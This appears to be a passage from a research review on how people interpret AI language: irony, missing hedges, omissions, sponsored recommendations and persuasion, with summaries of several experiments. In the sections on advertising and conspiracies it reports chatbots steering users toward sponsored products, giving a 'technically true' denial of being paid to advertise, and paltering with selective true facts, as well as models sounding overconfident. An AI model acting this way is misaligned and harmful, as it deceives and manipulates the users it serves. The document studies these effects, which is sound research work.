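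Wu and Cai explain the irony result in the same way. If the speaker may not know better, a mistake easily explains a remark that doesn't fit. They give no numerical example, but one is easy to construct from their settings for knowledge and some invented numbers.

Suppose there are ten things that a speaker might mean after hearing about the fried chicken. A knowledgeable speaker has a 50% chance of meaning that this diet is unhealthy and no chance of meaning that it is healthy. A speaker with no knowledge has a 10% chance of meaning each of the ten. For an adult with a knowledge setting of 0.85, the probabilities before the reply are

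$$P(\text{unhealthy}) = 0.85 \times 0.5 + 0.15 \times 0.1 = 0.44$$

$$P(\text{healthy}) = 0.15 \times 0.1 = 0.015$$

For a language model with a setting of 0.25, the same calculation gives 0.20 for "unhealthy" and 0.075 for "healthy". "Unhealthy" is now less than three times as likely as "healthy", down from about 29 times.

Now suppose that a speaker who means "unhealthy" would say "You eat so healthily!" 30% of the time, and that one who means "healthy" would say it 60% of the time. The probability that the reply is ironic is then

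$$\text{adult: } \frac{0.44 \times 0.3}{0.44 \times 0.3 + 0.015 \times 0.6} \approx 94\%$$

$$\text{language model: } \frac{0.20 \times 0.3}{0.20 \times 0.3 + 0.075 \times 0.6} \approx 57\%$$

Irony remains the better guess for both speakers, as it did in the experiment, but a mistake is much more plausible from the language model. The listener reasons the same way about both, and the calculation does not include whether a speaker is a machine.

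Other beliefs could produce the same pattern, however. People may think that an AI companion knows what is healthy but seldom jokes, which would be a difference in identity in the model's terms. If the companion's knowledge setting is 0.85, like the adult's, but it would express "unhealthy" ironically only 5% of the time, the probability of irony is about 71%.

Participants often chose the option that the AI had misunderstood the statement. They may have thought that it failed to take in what the person said, rather than that it believes fried chicken is healthy. In their model, Wu and Cai treat how well a partner understands other people's words as a matter of fidelity, and they assume that fidelity is the same whether the partner is speaking or listening. They concede that this assumption may fail for machines, because people may expect a system that writes fluently to misunderstand what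 it is told. If so, the irony result may have little to do with the knowledge that participants attribute to the AI.

The model also does not easily explain the results of the reference game. Wu and Cai say that people infer less from a child's messages because people think a child's fidelity is low. By the same reasoning, people should infer at least as much from a language model as from an adult, but they inferred less from ChatGPT.

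### Knowledge or intention

Wu and Cai say their explanation is compatible with a partial intentional stance, but the two accounts make different predictions. If people are reluctant to attribute intentions to AI because it is an AI, convincing them that it knows a lot about diet should make little difference to how much irony they hear. If they take its remark as a mistake because they doubt its knowledge, the same information should make them hear more irony, and they should also hear less irony from a person who might not know better, such as someone who has never heard of the dish.

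Researchers could test both ideas in one experiment by attributing the remarks to a well-informed person, a poorly informed person, a well-informed AI and a poorly informed AI. If only knowledge matters, people should interpret the remarks of the two well-informed speakers as ironic equally often. If they do so less often for the well-informed AI, that would suggest they also see less intention, or less inclination to joke, in a machine. To rule out misunderstanding, the AI could first repeat what the person had said, as in "Fried chicken all day? You eat so healthily!"

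The accounts may also lead to different predictions about how people will respond to future AI. Rao and colleagues suggest that people in Utsumi and colleagues' early study applied their habits from human conversation to a simple system without thinking, whereas more humanlike systems make people consider whether a mind produced the words. If that is right, better AI could make people more hesitant to interpret its statements as ironic. But Rao and colleagues note that the two studies also differed in language, design and type of irony.

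Wu and Cai expect their description of AI to become outdated. As people come to think that language models know more, the reduction in their response to the models' implausible statements should shrink. If people come to think that a model knows more than an adult, which Wu and Cai illustrate with a knowledge setting of 0.93, its implausible statements should surprise them more than an adult's. Their prediction is about implausible statements, but the same reasoning applies to irony. In the example above, that setting raises the probability of irony from the language model to 97%, slightly above the adult's 94%.

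They describe this as "a prediction rather than a finding", and nobody has yet tested it directly. They propose telling people that their partner is an expert or a novice. This should change how people respond to implausible statements but have little effect on how they respond to bad grammar. They also suggest asking people how knowledgeable and reliable they think each kind of partner is, so that the settings no longer depend on the results they are meant to explain.

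Some evidence suggests that people revise their beliefs about machines. In older studies, people repeated a computer's words more than a person's. Wu and Cai cite newer work in which people adapted their wording to language models about as much as to other people, or copied a speaker's sentence structure less when they thought the speaker was artificial. These studies measured what people said to machines rather than how they interpreted what machines said.

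The closest evidence on interpretation is that "set the moon" produced a larger N400 in readers who thought language models had more humanlike knowledge. This fits the prediction, but the readers gave those ratings at the end of the experiment, and people who differ in their opinion of AI may differ in other ways too. A similar comparison isn't possible for the irony experiment, because Rao and colleagues did not ask participants how familiar they were with AI or how smart they thought it was.

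## What readers infer from a chatbot's confident answer

Listeners usually assume that a speaker has grounds for what he says, unless he openly breaks the maxim of quality, as in irony. Suppose a woman in a garden centre asks an assistant whether a plant is safe for cats, and he says, "Yes, it's safe." If he had been guessing, he could have kept to the maxim by adding a hedge (wording that marks uncertainty), such as "I think so". He didn't, so she concludes that he has good grounds and that the plant is probably safe.

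How much the missing hedge should add to her confidence depends on how well the assistant's hedges track his mistakes. As an example with invented numbers, suppose he is right 70% of the time, and he hedges 80% of his wrong answers but only 20% of his right ones. Then

$$p(\text{right} \mid \text{no hedge}) = \frac{0.7 \times 0.8}{0.7 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.2} \approx 90\%$$

Now suppose she asks a chatbot that is also right 70% of the time but never hedges. Its answer is still only 70% likely to be right, and the missing hedge doesn't change that. If she expects the chatbot to hedge as the assistant does, she will be 20 points too confident. Even if the plant is safe, she will overestimate how good the chatbot's grounds were.

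A reader may be 90% confident in a chatbot's answer because of what she inferred from its wording. She could also be that confident without inferring anything from the wording, because she thinks chatbots are right 90% of the time or because a long explanation impressed her. The results of most experiments on confident answers are consistent with all three explanations.

### Wording that does not track accuracy

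*Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reviews several studies of how language models express uncertainty. Ulmer and colleagues (2025) found that models tend to prioritize helpfulness and decisiveness over expressing uncertainty, so they make limited use of hedges. Eikema and colleagues (2025) found that models' hedges are inconsistent, although further training improved them. In a 2023 study, models stated an average confidence of 94%, regardless of how good their explanations were.

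A hedge can also mislead if the model uses it for one probability and the reader takes it to mean another. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) examines this mismatch.

A model could avoid misleading people by declining to answer when it is likely to be wrong. But *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports that most leading models seldom decline, and so give many false answers.

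As models become more accurate, the missing hedge does less harm on average. If the chatbot in the example were right 95% of the time, a reader who expected it to hedge like the assistant would be about 99% confident, only four points too high. But she would be just as confident in the 5% of answers that were wrong.

### What readers think a model knows

A model's internal calculations contain more information about its reliability than its wording does. When it chooses between options A, B, C and D, it assigns a probability to each letter. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) used the probability of the chosen letter as a measure of the model's confidence. For trivia questions with short answers, they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability the model assigned to "true".

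They then asked 122 people in the United States how likely the answers were to be right. Each person saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation. One group read multiple-choice answers from GPT-3.5 on subjects such as high-school physics, another read answers from PaLM 2, and a third read trivia answers from a small version of GPT-4o. The participants never saw the models' probabilities.

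The researchers scored both the models' and the readers' confidence in two ways. The first was calibration error. They sorted the estimates into ranges and compared the average estimate in each range with the share of answers that were actually right:

$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,\left|\,\text{average estimate}_m - \text{share right}_m\right|$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of estimates in range $m$ and $N$ is the total number of estimates. If readers estimated that each answer in a set had about a 90% chance of being right, but only 60% were right, the error for that range would be about 30 percentage points.

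The second score was the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. Someone who could not tell right answers from wrong ones would score 50%.

| Source of the answers | Calibration error: model | Calibration error: readers | Right rated above wrong: model | Right rated above wrong: readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 10.4 points | 26.4 points | 75% | 59% |
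| PaLM 2 | 15.4 points | 29.1 points | 75% | 60% |
| GPT-4o | 14.1 points | 16.5 points | 78% | 59% |

Readers were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. On the multiple-choice questions, they also generally overestimated the language models' accuracy, although Wu and Cai assume in their model that people credit language models with little knowledge.

The choice of questions probably accounts for some of this overconfidence. Steyvers and colleagues included many questions on which the models had low confidence, so that all confidence levels were represented. GPT-3.5 was right on 55% of the selected questions and 63% of the full set, and GPT-4o was right on 63% and 85%. A reader who knew how accurate GPT-4o usually was would have overestimated it here. But PaLM 2 did about as well on the selected questions (50%) as on the full set (51%), and its readers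 had the largest calibration error.

The claim that readers are much worse calibrated than the model also fits GPT-4o poorly, since their calibration errors differ by only 2.4 points. The gap between readers and models in telling right answers from wrong ones is more consistent across the three models.

The researchers' instructions may have contributed to the confident wording, because they gave the model its own answer and asked it to explain that answer, without inviting it to express doubt. A typical explanation began "The answer is", followed by reasons. The experiment can't show that readers inferred anything from the lack of hedging, since someone who always gave language models 80%, regardless of wording, would show the same overconfidence.

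### Wording matched to the model's confidence

In a second experiment, with 179 people, the researchers began each explanation with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", or a close variant. The explanations were long, short or limited to this opening statement. Readers' confidence rose with each step from "not sure" to "sure" for all three models.

However, the explanations differed in more than their openings. The researchers had asked the model to explain why it was not sure, so the hedged versions often gave reasons for doubt. One short explanation expressed doubt about a correct answer and then stated that a different option was correct. A further experiment with 81 people partly addressed this problem by having the model rewrite its original explanation in a more or less confident tone, and the results were similar.

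Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's confidence, by discarding the readers' estimates where it didn't. For GPT-3.5, they kept estimates for "not sure" explanations only when the model's confidence was 65% or below, and for "sure" explanations only when it was above 75%. In the remaining estimates, the readers' calibration error was 15.0 points, down from 26.4 with the original explanations. Their chance of rating a right answer above a wrong one was 69%, up from 59%.

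They chose those cut-offs for their good scores on the same data, which makes the improvement look somewhat larger than it would be with new readers. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, the error for GPT-3.5 was 20.3 points and the chance was 65%, still better than with the original wording.

According to UC Irvine (2025), Steyvers suggested that developers could train models to give explanations that help users gauge uncertainty, but no participant in the experiments used such a model. Each participant saw "I am not sure" attached to both high-confidence and low-confidence answers. People who spent weeks using a system whose wording matched its confidence might learn to rely on its hedges more than these participants did.

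Better estimates of when the model was wrong did not help participants find the right answer. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also answered each question themselves, and they agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different option, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Their accuracy was no higher in the cases with matched wording.

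Wording that matches a model's confidence can also tell readers only so much. A model that is right 70% of the time and always says it is "about 70% sure" is perfectly calibrated, but readers can't tell from this which answers are wrong. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust* notes that measures of a model's confidence typically rank a right answer above a wrong one 70% to 85% of the time on factual questions. In its example, a model could cut its error rate from 25% to 5% only by withholding more than half of its correct answers. If the model hedged those answers instead, readers would see hedges on more than half of its correct answers.

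### Hedges on medical answers

Hedges did improve accuracy in an earlier experiment, in which participants could look things up. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, asked 404 people in the United States eight yes-or-no medical questions that most could not have answered from memory. Most participants also saw answers attributed to a fictional search engine called "AI system A". These answers came from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023, and the researchers chose questions so that exactly half of the answers were wrong.

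One group saw unhedged answers beginning with "Yes" or "No". For a second group, half of the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". A third group saw impersonal hedges such as "It's unclear, but it seems like". The hedged answers were chosen at random, and the rest of each response stayed the same. A fourth group saw no AI responses.

| | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI responses |
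|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the system | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Correct overall | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Correct when the system was right | 88.5% | 90.2% | 88.7% | 77.9% |
| Correct when the system was wrong | 33.0% | 47.8% | 40.1% | 64.7% |

First-person hedges reliably reduced people's agreement with the AI and raised their accuracy. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects in the same direction, which could have been due to chance. People who saw no AI responses did best, but the AI in this study was right no more than half the time.

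Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, so a hedge gave no information about whether a response was wrong. Their data suggest that hedges helped by prompting people to check. In the first-person group, participants drew on their own internet search for about 34% of their answers after hedged responses, compared with 23% after unhedged ones.

Random hedging would probably make people less accurate if the system were more accurate. In the group with impersonal hedges, people were correct 83.1% of the time when a right answer carried a hedge, compared with 94.8% when it didn't. When the answer was wrong, they were correct 48.0% of the time with a hedge and 32.8% without one. On those figures, if the system were right 90% of the time, hedging an answer at random would lower people's accuracy by about nine percentage points.

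The researchers also asked the 186 people who had seen hedges when and why the system used them. More than half thought it had been unable to answer properly, for instance because it found conflicting information. Three described the hedges as something like an instrument reading. One of them guessed that there was "some sort of certainty variable" and that a message appeared when the score was too low. A participant in the first-person group said of the unhedged answers: "If the AI seemed confident I assumed he was correct most of the time."

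*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) compared many more phrases, using trivia questions. People relied on 4% of answers beginning "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% of those beginning "I'm pretty sure it's" and 84% of those beginning "I am sure it's". Steyvers and colleagues point out that the answers did not come from a real model. The percentages are all multiples of four, so each phrase may have had as few as 25 judgments. Small differences between similar phrases therefore mean little, but the gap between 4% and 84% is far too large to be chance.

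Kim and colleagues' participants were all in the United States, and people elsewhere may interpret hedges differently. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) extends the concern about overreliance beyond English.

People were also less willing to use the system when it hedged in the first person. Their willingness averaged 2.91 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.25 without hedges. One participant found the answers "very non-committal". This may help explain why chatbots hedge so little. Steyvers and colleagues suspect that developers make models sound convincing by training them on which answers people prefer, since people tend to prefer longer and more detailed explanations.

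### Testing the inference from a missing hedge

When an answer begins "I'm not sure", the doubt is explicit, so people can lose confidence in the answer without drawing an implicature. In the garden centre, the woman took the absence of such words to mean that the assistant was sure, because she expected him to hedge when he wasn't.

If readers make this inference about machines, they should give more weight to an unhedged answer when the system hedges some of its other answers. Kim and colleagues did not test this, but their averages allow a rough comparison. When the system never hedged, people agreed with 80.9% of its answers. When it sometimes hedged, they agreed with 79.5% of the unhedged answers if the hedges were in the first person and 84.7% if they were impersonal. Their average confidence in the unhedged answers was 3.88 out of 5 in the first-person group, and 3.95 in both the impersonal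 group and the group that saw no hedges.

There is no clear sign that unhedged answers gained credibility. The first-person group may even have become warier of everything the system displayed. When an unhedged answer was wrong, this group was correct about 44% of the time, compared with 33% for the group that saw no hedges. General distrust would explain that difference. If people had instead taken a missing hedge to mean that the system was sure, they should have been correct less often than the no-hedge group. However, people who saw no hedges may have assumed from the start that the system would say when it was unsure. If so, they would already have fully trusted its plain "Yes".

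To separate the effect of wording from general trust, researchers could tell all readers that a system is right 70% of the time. They would tell half of the readers that the system can mark doubtful answers, and the other half that it cannot. Both groups would then see the same unhedged answer. Readers who ignore the missing hedge should be about 70% confident in the answer in either group, while those who take it as a sign of confidence should be more confident if they were told the system could hedge.

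Researchers could tell some readers that the answer came from a pharmacist and others that it came from a chatbot. This would show whether readers expect machines to express doubt as people do. The pharmacist would need a reason for being unable to hedge, such as a form with only two boxes. Without the human comparison, a positive result might show only that people can apply a rule they have just read, although Mayn's participants mostly failed to use the rule behind a random program's messages.

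In Steyvers and colleagues' experiment, long explanations (typically 115 words for GPT-3.5) made readers more confident than short ones (34 words), and short ones made them more confident than a bare statement of confidence (9 words). The longer explanations did not help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues conclude that people were processing the text superficially and using length as a cue.

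Another possibility is that readers took a longer explanation as some evidence that the answer had better grounds. A person who can give four reasons for an answer usually knows more about it than someone who can give one. This inference would not be superficial, but it is misleading with language models because they can produce reasons for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one. An experiment could distinguish the two accounts by padding an explanation with repetition for some readers and adding new reasons for others, while keeping the length the same.

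*Fostering appropriate reliance on large language models* provides some evidence that readers pay attention to an explanation's content, not only its length. In an experiment with 308 people, explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers, but people relied less on incorrect answers when the explanation was inconsistent or the response included sources.

Arguments can also persuade people whatever they think of the source. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* describes an experiment in which an AI argued against participants' unfounded beliefs. Belief in conspiracy theories fell by about 12 percentage points on average, whether the researchers had described the AI as a machine or as a human expert. Only 45% of those in the expert condition later described the speaker as human, which weakens the comparison, but the result was similar among those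 who did. The experiment did not vary how certain the AI sounded, so it does not show what people infer when hedges are missing.

### Lies told by a robot

Under the maxim of quality, speakers should be sincere and have good grounds for what they say. Readers may expect a machine to be accurate without expecting it to be sincere, just as drivers do with a fuel gauge.

Kim and colleagues' results suggest that a few participants considered the system's motives. They thought the hedges were there to make the system seem more human, protect its credibility or avoid responsibility for mistakes. The trust questionnaire covered the system's integrity as well as its ability, but the researchers averaged the ratings into one score, so it can't show whether people expected sincerity. The score did not change reliably with the hedges.

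In *Can a Robot Lie?*, Kneer (2021) compared how people judge an insincere robot and an insincere human. The 333 participants read about Ken, a hotel receptionist who was either an experienced employee or "an advanced robot driven by artificial intelligence". A guest asks to speak to the manager. Ken thinks that the manager is in her office and that she doesn't want to be disturbed, so he replies that she is not in the hotel. In one version she is in her office. In the other she has gone out without Ken's knowledge, so his statement happens to be true.

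When the statement was false, 92% of participants said that Ken had lied, whether he was a person or a robot. When it was accidentally true, 75% said that the person had lied and 64% said that the robot had, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants also blamed the robot about as much as they blamed the person.

The only reliable difference was that, when the statement was accidentally true, people were more willing to say that the human had intended to deceive the guest. But in every version, about three-quarters or more of the participants thought that Ken intended to do so. Participants also distinguished lying from successfully deceiving someone, since fewer than 20% thought that the guest had actually been deceived when the statement was true.

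In the irony experiment, by contrast, people were readier to see a deliberate untruth in a person's words than in an AI's. The results probably differ because participants in that experiment had to work out more for themselves. Kneer told participants what Ken knew and thought, and that the robot could make its own decisions. Once they accepted this, they had only to decide whether saying the opposite counts as a lie. Readers of the ironic remarks had to judge from the dialogue alone whether the AI knew that fried chicken was unhealthy.

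Kneer cites other evidence that people's answers depend on how researchers ask. In a study by Banks, people reasoned about robots much as they did about humans in tests involving white lies and false beliefs, but they would not say outright that robots have minds. In another study, participants could say either that an AI had knowledge or that it had "knowledge" in quotation marks, and most chose the version without quotation marks.

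Later experiments address related questions. Neuroscience News' *Robot Deception* describes one in which 498 people each judged one of three kinds of deception by a robot: lying, hiding a capacity or internal state it had, or suggesting one it lacked. People approved least of hiding. The experiment did not cover chatbots that sound certain when their internal confidence is low, though that might seem to be a form of hiding. HERA's *NIHAI*, a summary of a European research project on norms in communication with AI, reports that people apply different moral standards to machines in some cases. In a 2025 paper from the project, participants were more likely to want an AI than a human to choose a fair option over the one with the greatest overall benefit. This finding is about what a machine should do rather than when it may assert something.

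### Whether a chatbot should have grounds for what it says

Philosophers disagree about what grounds a speaker needs to assert something. In *Experimental Work on the Norms of Assertion*, Turri argues that assertions should express knowledge. On this view, a confident false answer always breaks the rule, because nobody can know something false. Others think a well-supported belief is enough, even if it is false. By that standard, a chatbot that repeats an error from a reliable encyclopedia might have done nothing improper, but one that guesses correctly would have acted improperly.

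Some philosophers doubt that such rules apply to chatbots at all. *Chatting with Bots* (2024) discusses Butlin and Viebahn's argument that a speaker can make an assertion only if others can properly sanction the speaker for a false statement. Butlin and Viebahn accept that users can keep track of a chatbot's reliability, and that developers' training may make it responsive to people's judgments of its credibility. But they argue that current chatbots can't be properly sanctioned because they fail a further condition.

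*Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) considers a reply based on an example from Freiman and Miller, in which an airport loudspeaker broadcasts the same announcement whether an employee or a computer makes it. Passengers seem to learn from it in the same way in both cases. An enthusiast could therefore call the computer's announcement a "quasi-assertion" and argue that it passes on information just as a human assertion does. The paper then gives a reason to think the two work differently.

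Passengers may rely on a gate announcement from a computer or an employee without thinking about who or what is responsible for it. Researchers could get a clearer idea of whether passengers hold both to the same standard by asking who did something improper when the announced gate was wrong. Passengers might blame an employee for the employee's own mistake but blame the airline for the computer's.

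Kneer's hotel scenario could similarly test the part of the maxim that matters most for confident answers. Suppose Ken tells the guest that the manager is out without having checked. He hasn't lied, because he has no belief about where she is. Ken could be a person for some participants and a robot for others. After reading his answer, participants could estimate how likely it was that he had checked, which would measure what they infer from his unhedged answer. They could then learn that he hadn't checked, and judge whether he should have said it and whether he should have added "I think".

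## What readers infer from what an AI system leaves out

Readers can draw conclusions from missing facts as well as from missing hedges. Kaplan's user did so when the database's reply left out that a course had never run. Chatbots leave out much more, since they may condense a long document into a few sentences or name one product out of thousands.

Grice's maxim of quantity helps explain why a reader might infer something from what an explanation leaves out. For example, a man who missed a credit-card payment last spring might ask why a bank's program refused him a loan and see the explanation "Your income is too low, and you started your job less than a year ago." Under the maxim, the explanation should have mentioned the missed payment if it had counted against him. The program has his records, so he concludes that the payment didn't matter. He would have less reason to conclude this if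 he had asked for only the main reason.

The maxim of relation supports a similar inference about recommendations. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot for a hotel where her baby will sleep well, close to the station, and it names one of the dozen there. The name is relevant to her question only if the hotel suits a baby, and if another hotel suited her better, the maxim of quantity would call for naming that one instead. So she infers that the named hotel is the best choice for her. If the chatbot lists five hotels, she may infer the same about the first, but with less reason, because some hotel has to come first and the list may be alphabetical.

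### A true answer about a savings account

A customer has £10,000 that she will need in a year. She tells her bank's chatbot this and asks whether to choose the ordinary savings account or the new Harbour account. It replies, "The Harbour account pays 5% interest in the first year, and the ordinary account pays 3%. Harbour has no monthly fee, and you can open it online today."

Every sentence is true, and she concludes that she will end up with more money in the Harbour account. But that account runs for two years, and the bank charges 4% of the deposit for closing it early. If she closed it after a year, she would earn £500 and pay £400, leaving her £100, while the ordinary account would have earned her £300.

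She could have made this mistake in several ways.

- She may know that such accounts often have a charge for early withdrawal, and assume that the chatbot would have mentioned one because she had said when she needed the money. In that case, she relied on its cooperation.
- She may never have thought about withdrawal charges and simply compared 5% with 3%. A poster showing the two rates would have misled her just as much.
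- She may have misunderstood the reply, for example by taking "in the first year" to mean that the account lasts only a year.

Asking her which account is better can't separate these explanations. It would help to ask, before and after the reply, how likely she thinks it is that the Harbour account has a withdrawal charge. Suppose she starts at 50% and expects a cooperative adviser to mention a charge nine times out of ten. After a reply that doesn't mention one, her estimate should be

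$$p(\text{charge} \mid \text{no mention}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.1}{0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 1} \approx 9\%$$

If she expects the bank's chatbot to mention a charge only one time in five, her estimate should fall only to 44%. If she infers nothing from the omission, it should stay at 50%.

In *JANUS*, Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) examined whether language models write one-sided replies like this when an institution has something to gain. They wrote 160 scenarios, each with three facts for a decision and three against. Twelve versions of language models summarised the facts twice, once under neutral instructions and once in the role of someone whose institution wanted a particular outcome, such as more customers.

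The institution's goal hardly changed which facts the models included. The largest shift, in a small Llama model, amounted to dropping one unfavourable fact in about every eleven summaries. The goal had more effect on the order and wording of the facts. With one version of DeepSeek v4, the share of pairs in which the favourable fact came before the unfavourable one rose by 17 percentage points. All twelve models also described the facts in terms more favourable to the institution, as when a salesperson calls a maximum cost of $8,900 "just $8,900".

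The reply about the Harbour account is therefore more misleading than most of these summaries. But a model with only six facts to report has little need to leave any out, while one summarising a bank's terms and conditions may have fifty pages to condense. Giannouris and colleagues also measured only what the models wrote, not what readers concluded from it.

### Explanations that don't contain the answer

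Xuan and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested 200 readers using four kinds of explanation for a machine-learning system's decisions. One described how the model was built. Another, a "decision surface", mapped which combinations of values led to which decision. A counterfactual explanation gave a change that would have reversed the decision, and a feature-importance explanation showed how much each factor had influenced it.

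All four explanations were faithful to the system, but each left something out. For instance, readers of a counterfactual might learn that the man would have got his loan with £3,000 more income, but not whether paying off a debt would also have worked. A chart with income at the top doesn't show how much more income he needed.

The researchers asked participants about information that the explanations contained and information that they left out. When the information was left out, the correct answer was that it could not be inferred. Participants recognised this most often with counterfactuals, but still only 39% of the time. They were also overconfident when they over-interpreted an explanation. They were especially likely to over-interpret explanations that they found easy to understand, such as feature importance and decision surfaces.

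That last result makes it unlikely that participants couldn't read the displays. But someone can read a chart correctly without knowing what charts of that kind leave out. A man who sees that income has the longest bar may think its length also shows how much more he needs to earn. He could misunderstand the display in this way without assuming that anyone had chosen the chart to help him.

The questions may also have misled participants. If a researcher shows a chart and asks a question about it, people will probably assume that the chart contains the answer. They would then be relying on the researcher's cooperation rather than the machine's, as Schwarz's students seem to have done. Letting participants answer "cannot infer" weakens this assumption but may not remove it.

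The experiment had no human source for comparison. People might infer more from a loan officer's omissions than from those in a standard chart, because the officer chooses which reasons to give the customer. Researchers could test this by attributing the same written explanation to either an officer or a program and asking participants how much the missed payment had mattered.

*Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations* (2025) proposes showing explanations in pairs, with the second clearing up misconceptions the first might cause. This resembles Joshi's rule that a speaker should add something to block a false conclusion. The second explanation could help whether readers misunderstood the first, lacked a fact or expected the first to be complete, so its success would not show which of these caused the problem.

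### Advertisements in chatbot answers

Advertising gives a company a reason, unrelated to the user's needs, to mention a product. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that Google extended advertising to its AI-written search summaries on desktop computers in May 2025, and that OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026. It also describes a study by Wu and colleagues in which most of 23 language models recommended a sponsored flight at about twice the price of the alternative when their instructions gently favoured the sponsored one. A traveller who assumed that the recommended flight was the best one for her would have been wrong, at least on price.

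Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, tested whether users notice advertisements within a chatbot's replies. They told 179 people that the study was about a chatbot's personality, and had them use it for tasks such as planning meals or drafting a cover letter. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o or the older GPT-3.5. For some participants, the system picked a product at random from ten that matched the topic, and the model worked it into the reply. Some of these participants also saw a small "Sponsored" link below each reply that contained an advertisement.

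In the groups with advertisements, 67% to 88% of participants noticed products or brands, but fewer realised that these were advertisements. About half of those shown the "Sponsored" link did not notice it. Participants rated GPT-4o as more credible and helpful with advertisements than without them, and rated it highest when the advertisements had no label. Each group had only about 30 people, so the size of these differences is uncertain.

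Some participants took the chatbot's mention of a brand as evidence of the brand's quality, which is similar to the inference about the hotel. One had noticed Coursera and LinkedIn and believed that the chatbot mentioned them "simply because they are popular and trustable sources". Another thought that the chatbot "seemed to pull information from credible sources".

They didn't necessarily think the chatbot was trying to help them, though. Tang and colleagues report that these users thought the brands came from the model's training. Popular websites appear often in training text, so a user could treat a brand's appearance as a rough measure of its popularity. That would be a false belief about how the system worked. People also already knew brands such as LinkedIn and may have trusted them for that reason.

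The ratings are even harder to interpret. A reply that names a real course and links to it can seem more useful than one that only suggests taking a course, even if the participant doesn't believe the named course is the best one. The researchers asked participants about the chatbot's general qualities, such as its neutrality, but not whether they thought better products existed.

One participant did notice that the chatbot had given a misleading answer. The participant had asked whether it was being paid to advertise, and it said no. The participant complained that it had tried to mislead by stating a "technically true thing". Perhaps nobody was paying the model itself, but the question was obviously about the company behind it.

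### When the first book is the sponsored one

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) came closer to testing whether people treat the first option as the best. They had 2,012 regular readers of e-books each choose a book to receive, some using a search engine and others a chatbot that ran on one of five recent language models. The researchers had picked a fifth of the books at random to be "sponsored", so sponsored books were on average no better or worse than the rest.

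Participants then said whether they noticed any steering and, if so, which books the system had favoured. The last column below gives the average share of the books they named that were sponsored, with a score of zero for anyone who noticed no steering.

| Treatment of sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine placed them near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
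| Chatbot placed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade people to choose them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade people, with a warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade people and hid this aim | 40.7% | 9.5% |

When the chatbot displayed sponsored books first, people picked one only 26.8% of the time, compared with about 20% if they had chosen at random. This rate was not reliably higher than with the search engine. If people inferred that the first book was the best one for them, that inference rarely decided their choice.

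They may have made the inference and still preferred another book after reading the descriptions. The books also appeared in a row that people could swipe through, so they may have attributed the order to the shop's page layout rather than the chatbot. A better test would have the chatbot answer "Which of these would I enjoy most?" with a single title.

Active persuasion had a much larger effect, but the chatbot was doing more than selecting books. It could praise a book and adapt the praise to what the participant had said, which gave people explicit reasons to choose it. If people had chosen sponsored books mainly because they assumed the chatbot was picking the books that suited them best, the warning and labels should have made a large difference. With them, the rate fell by 5.7 points, which could have been chance. However, people may have thought that a chatbot would promote only sponsored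 books that matched their taste.

Salvi and colleagues also let participants exchange their book for a dollar, then explained which books had been sponsored and offered the exchange again. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each group that had faced persuasion and by 3.2 points when the chatbot had only placed sponsored books first. The 1.2-point drop with the search engine was not reliable. Some people may have valued a book partly because they thought the chatbot had chosen it for them. But the drop was just as large among those who had seen the warning and labels from the start, so annoyance at the experiment could also explain it.

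These choices don't show that anyone held a false belief. A sponsored novel can be as enjoyable as any other, and the researchers didn't ask participants whether they thought it was the best match in the catalogue.

### True facts in favour of a conspiracy theory

Some experiments from 2026 measure beliefs after a chatbot has given selective information, but none of them isolates implicature. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked people to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discuss it with a chatbot. The chatbot argued for the theory with some participants and against it with others. In one experiment, with 818 people, the researchers instructed GPT-4o to persuade using only accurate and truthful arguments.

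When the model was told to be truthful and to argue for the theory, belief rose by an average of 4.6 points on a scale from 0 to 100. In an earlier experiment, the same model without the truthfulness instruction raised belief by 11.9 points. Part of the difference arose because the model told to be truthful didn't argue for the theory at all in 15% of the conversations. Belief fell by about 14 points in those conversations, which implies a rise of nearly 8 points in the rest.

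Another AI system checked the model's claims and rated 5.9% of those supporting the theory as clearly false. Belief still rose by about 5 points in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims. Costello and colleagues think the model was "paltering", which means using true statements to create a false impression. It could do this by stressing suggestive facts or leaving out the context that explained them.

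A participant who knew nothing about the theory would learn several facts in its favour and few against it. She could become more confident simply because she didn't know the other facts, even if she realised that the chatbot was taking one side. Or she might assume that a chatbot would mention any good objection, and infer from the omission that there was none. The chatbot also argued openly for the theory, so she could accept its conclusion without inferring anything unstated.

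Participants in the two earlier experiments, which had no rule about truthfulness, rated the chatbot that argued for the theory as no more biased than the one that argued against it. This is only indirect evidence that they expected a fair selection of facts.

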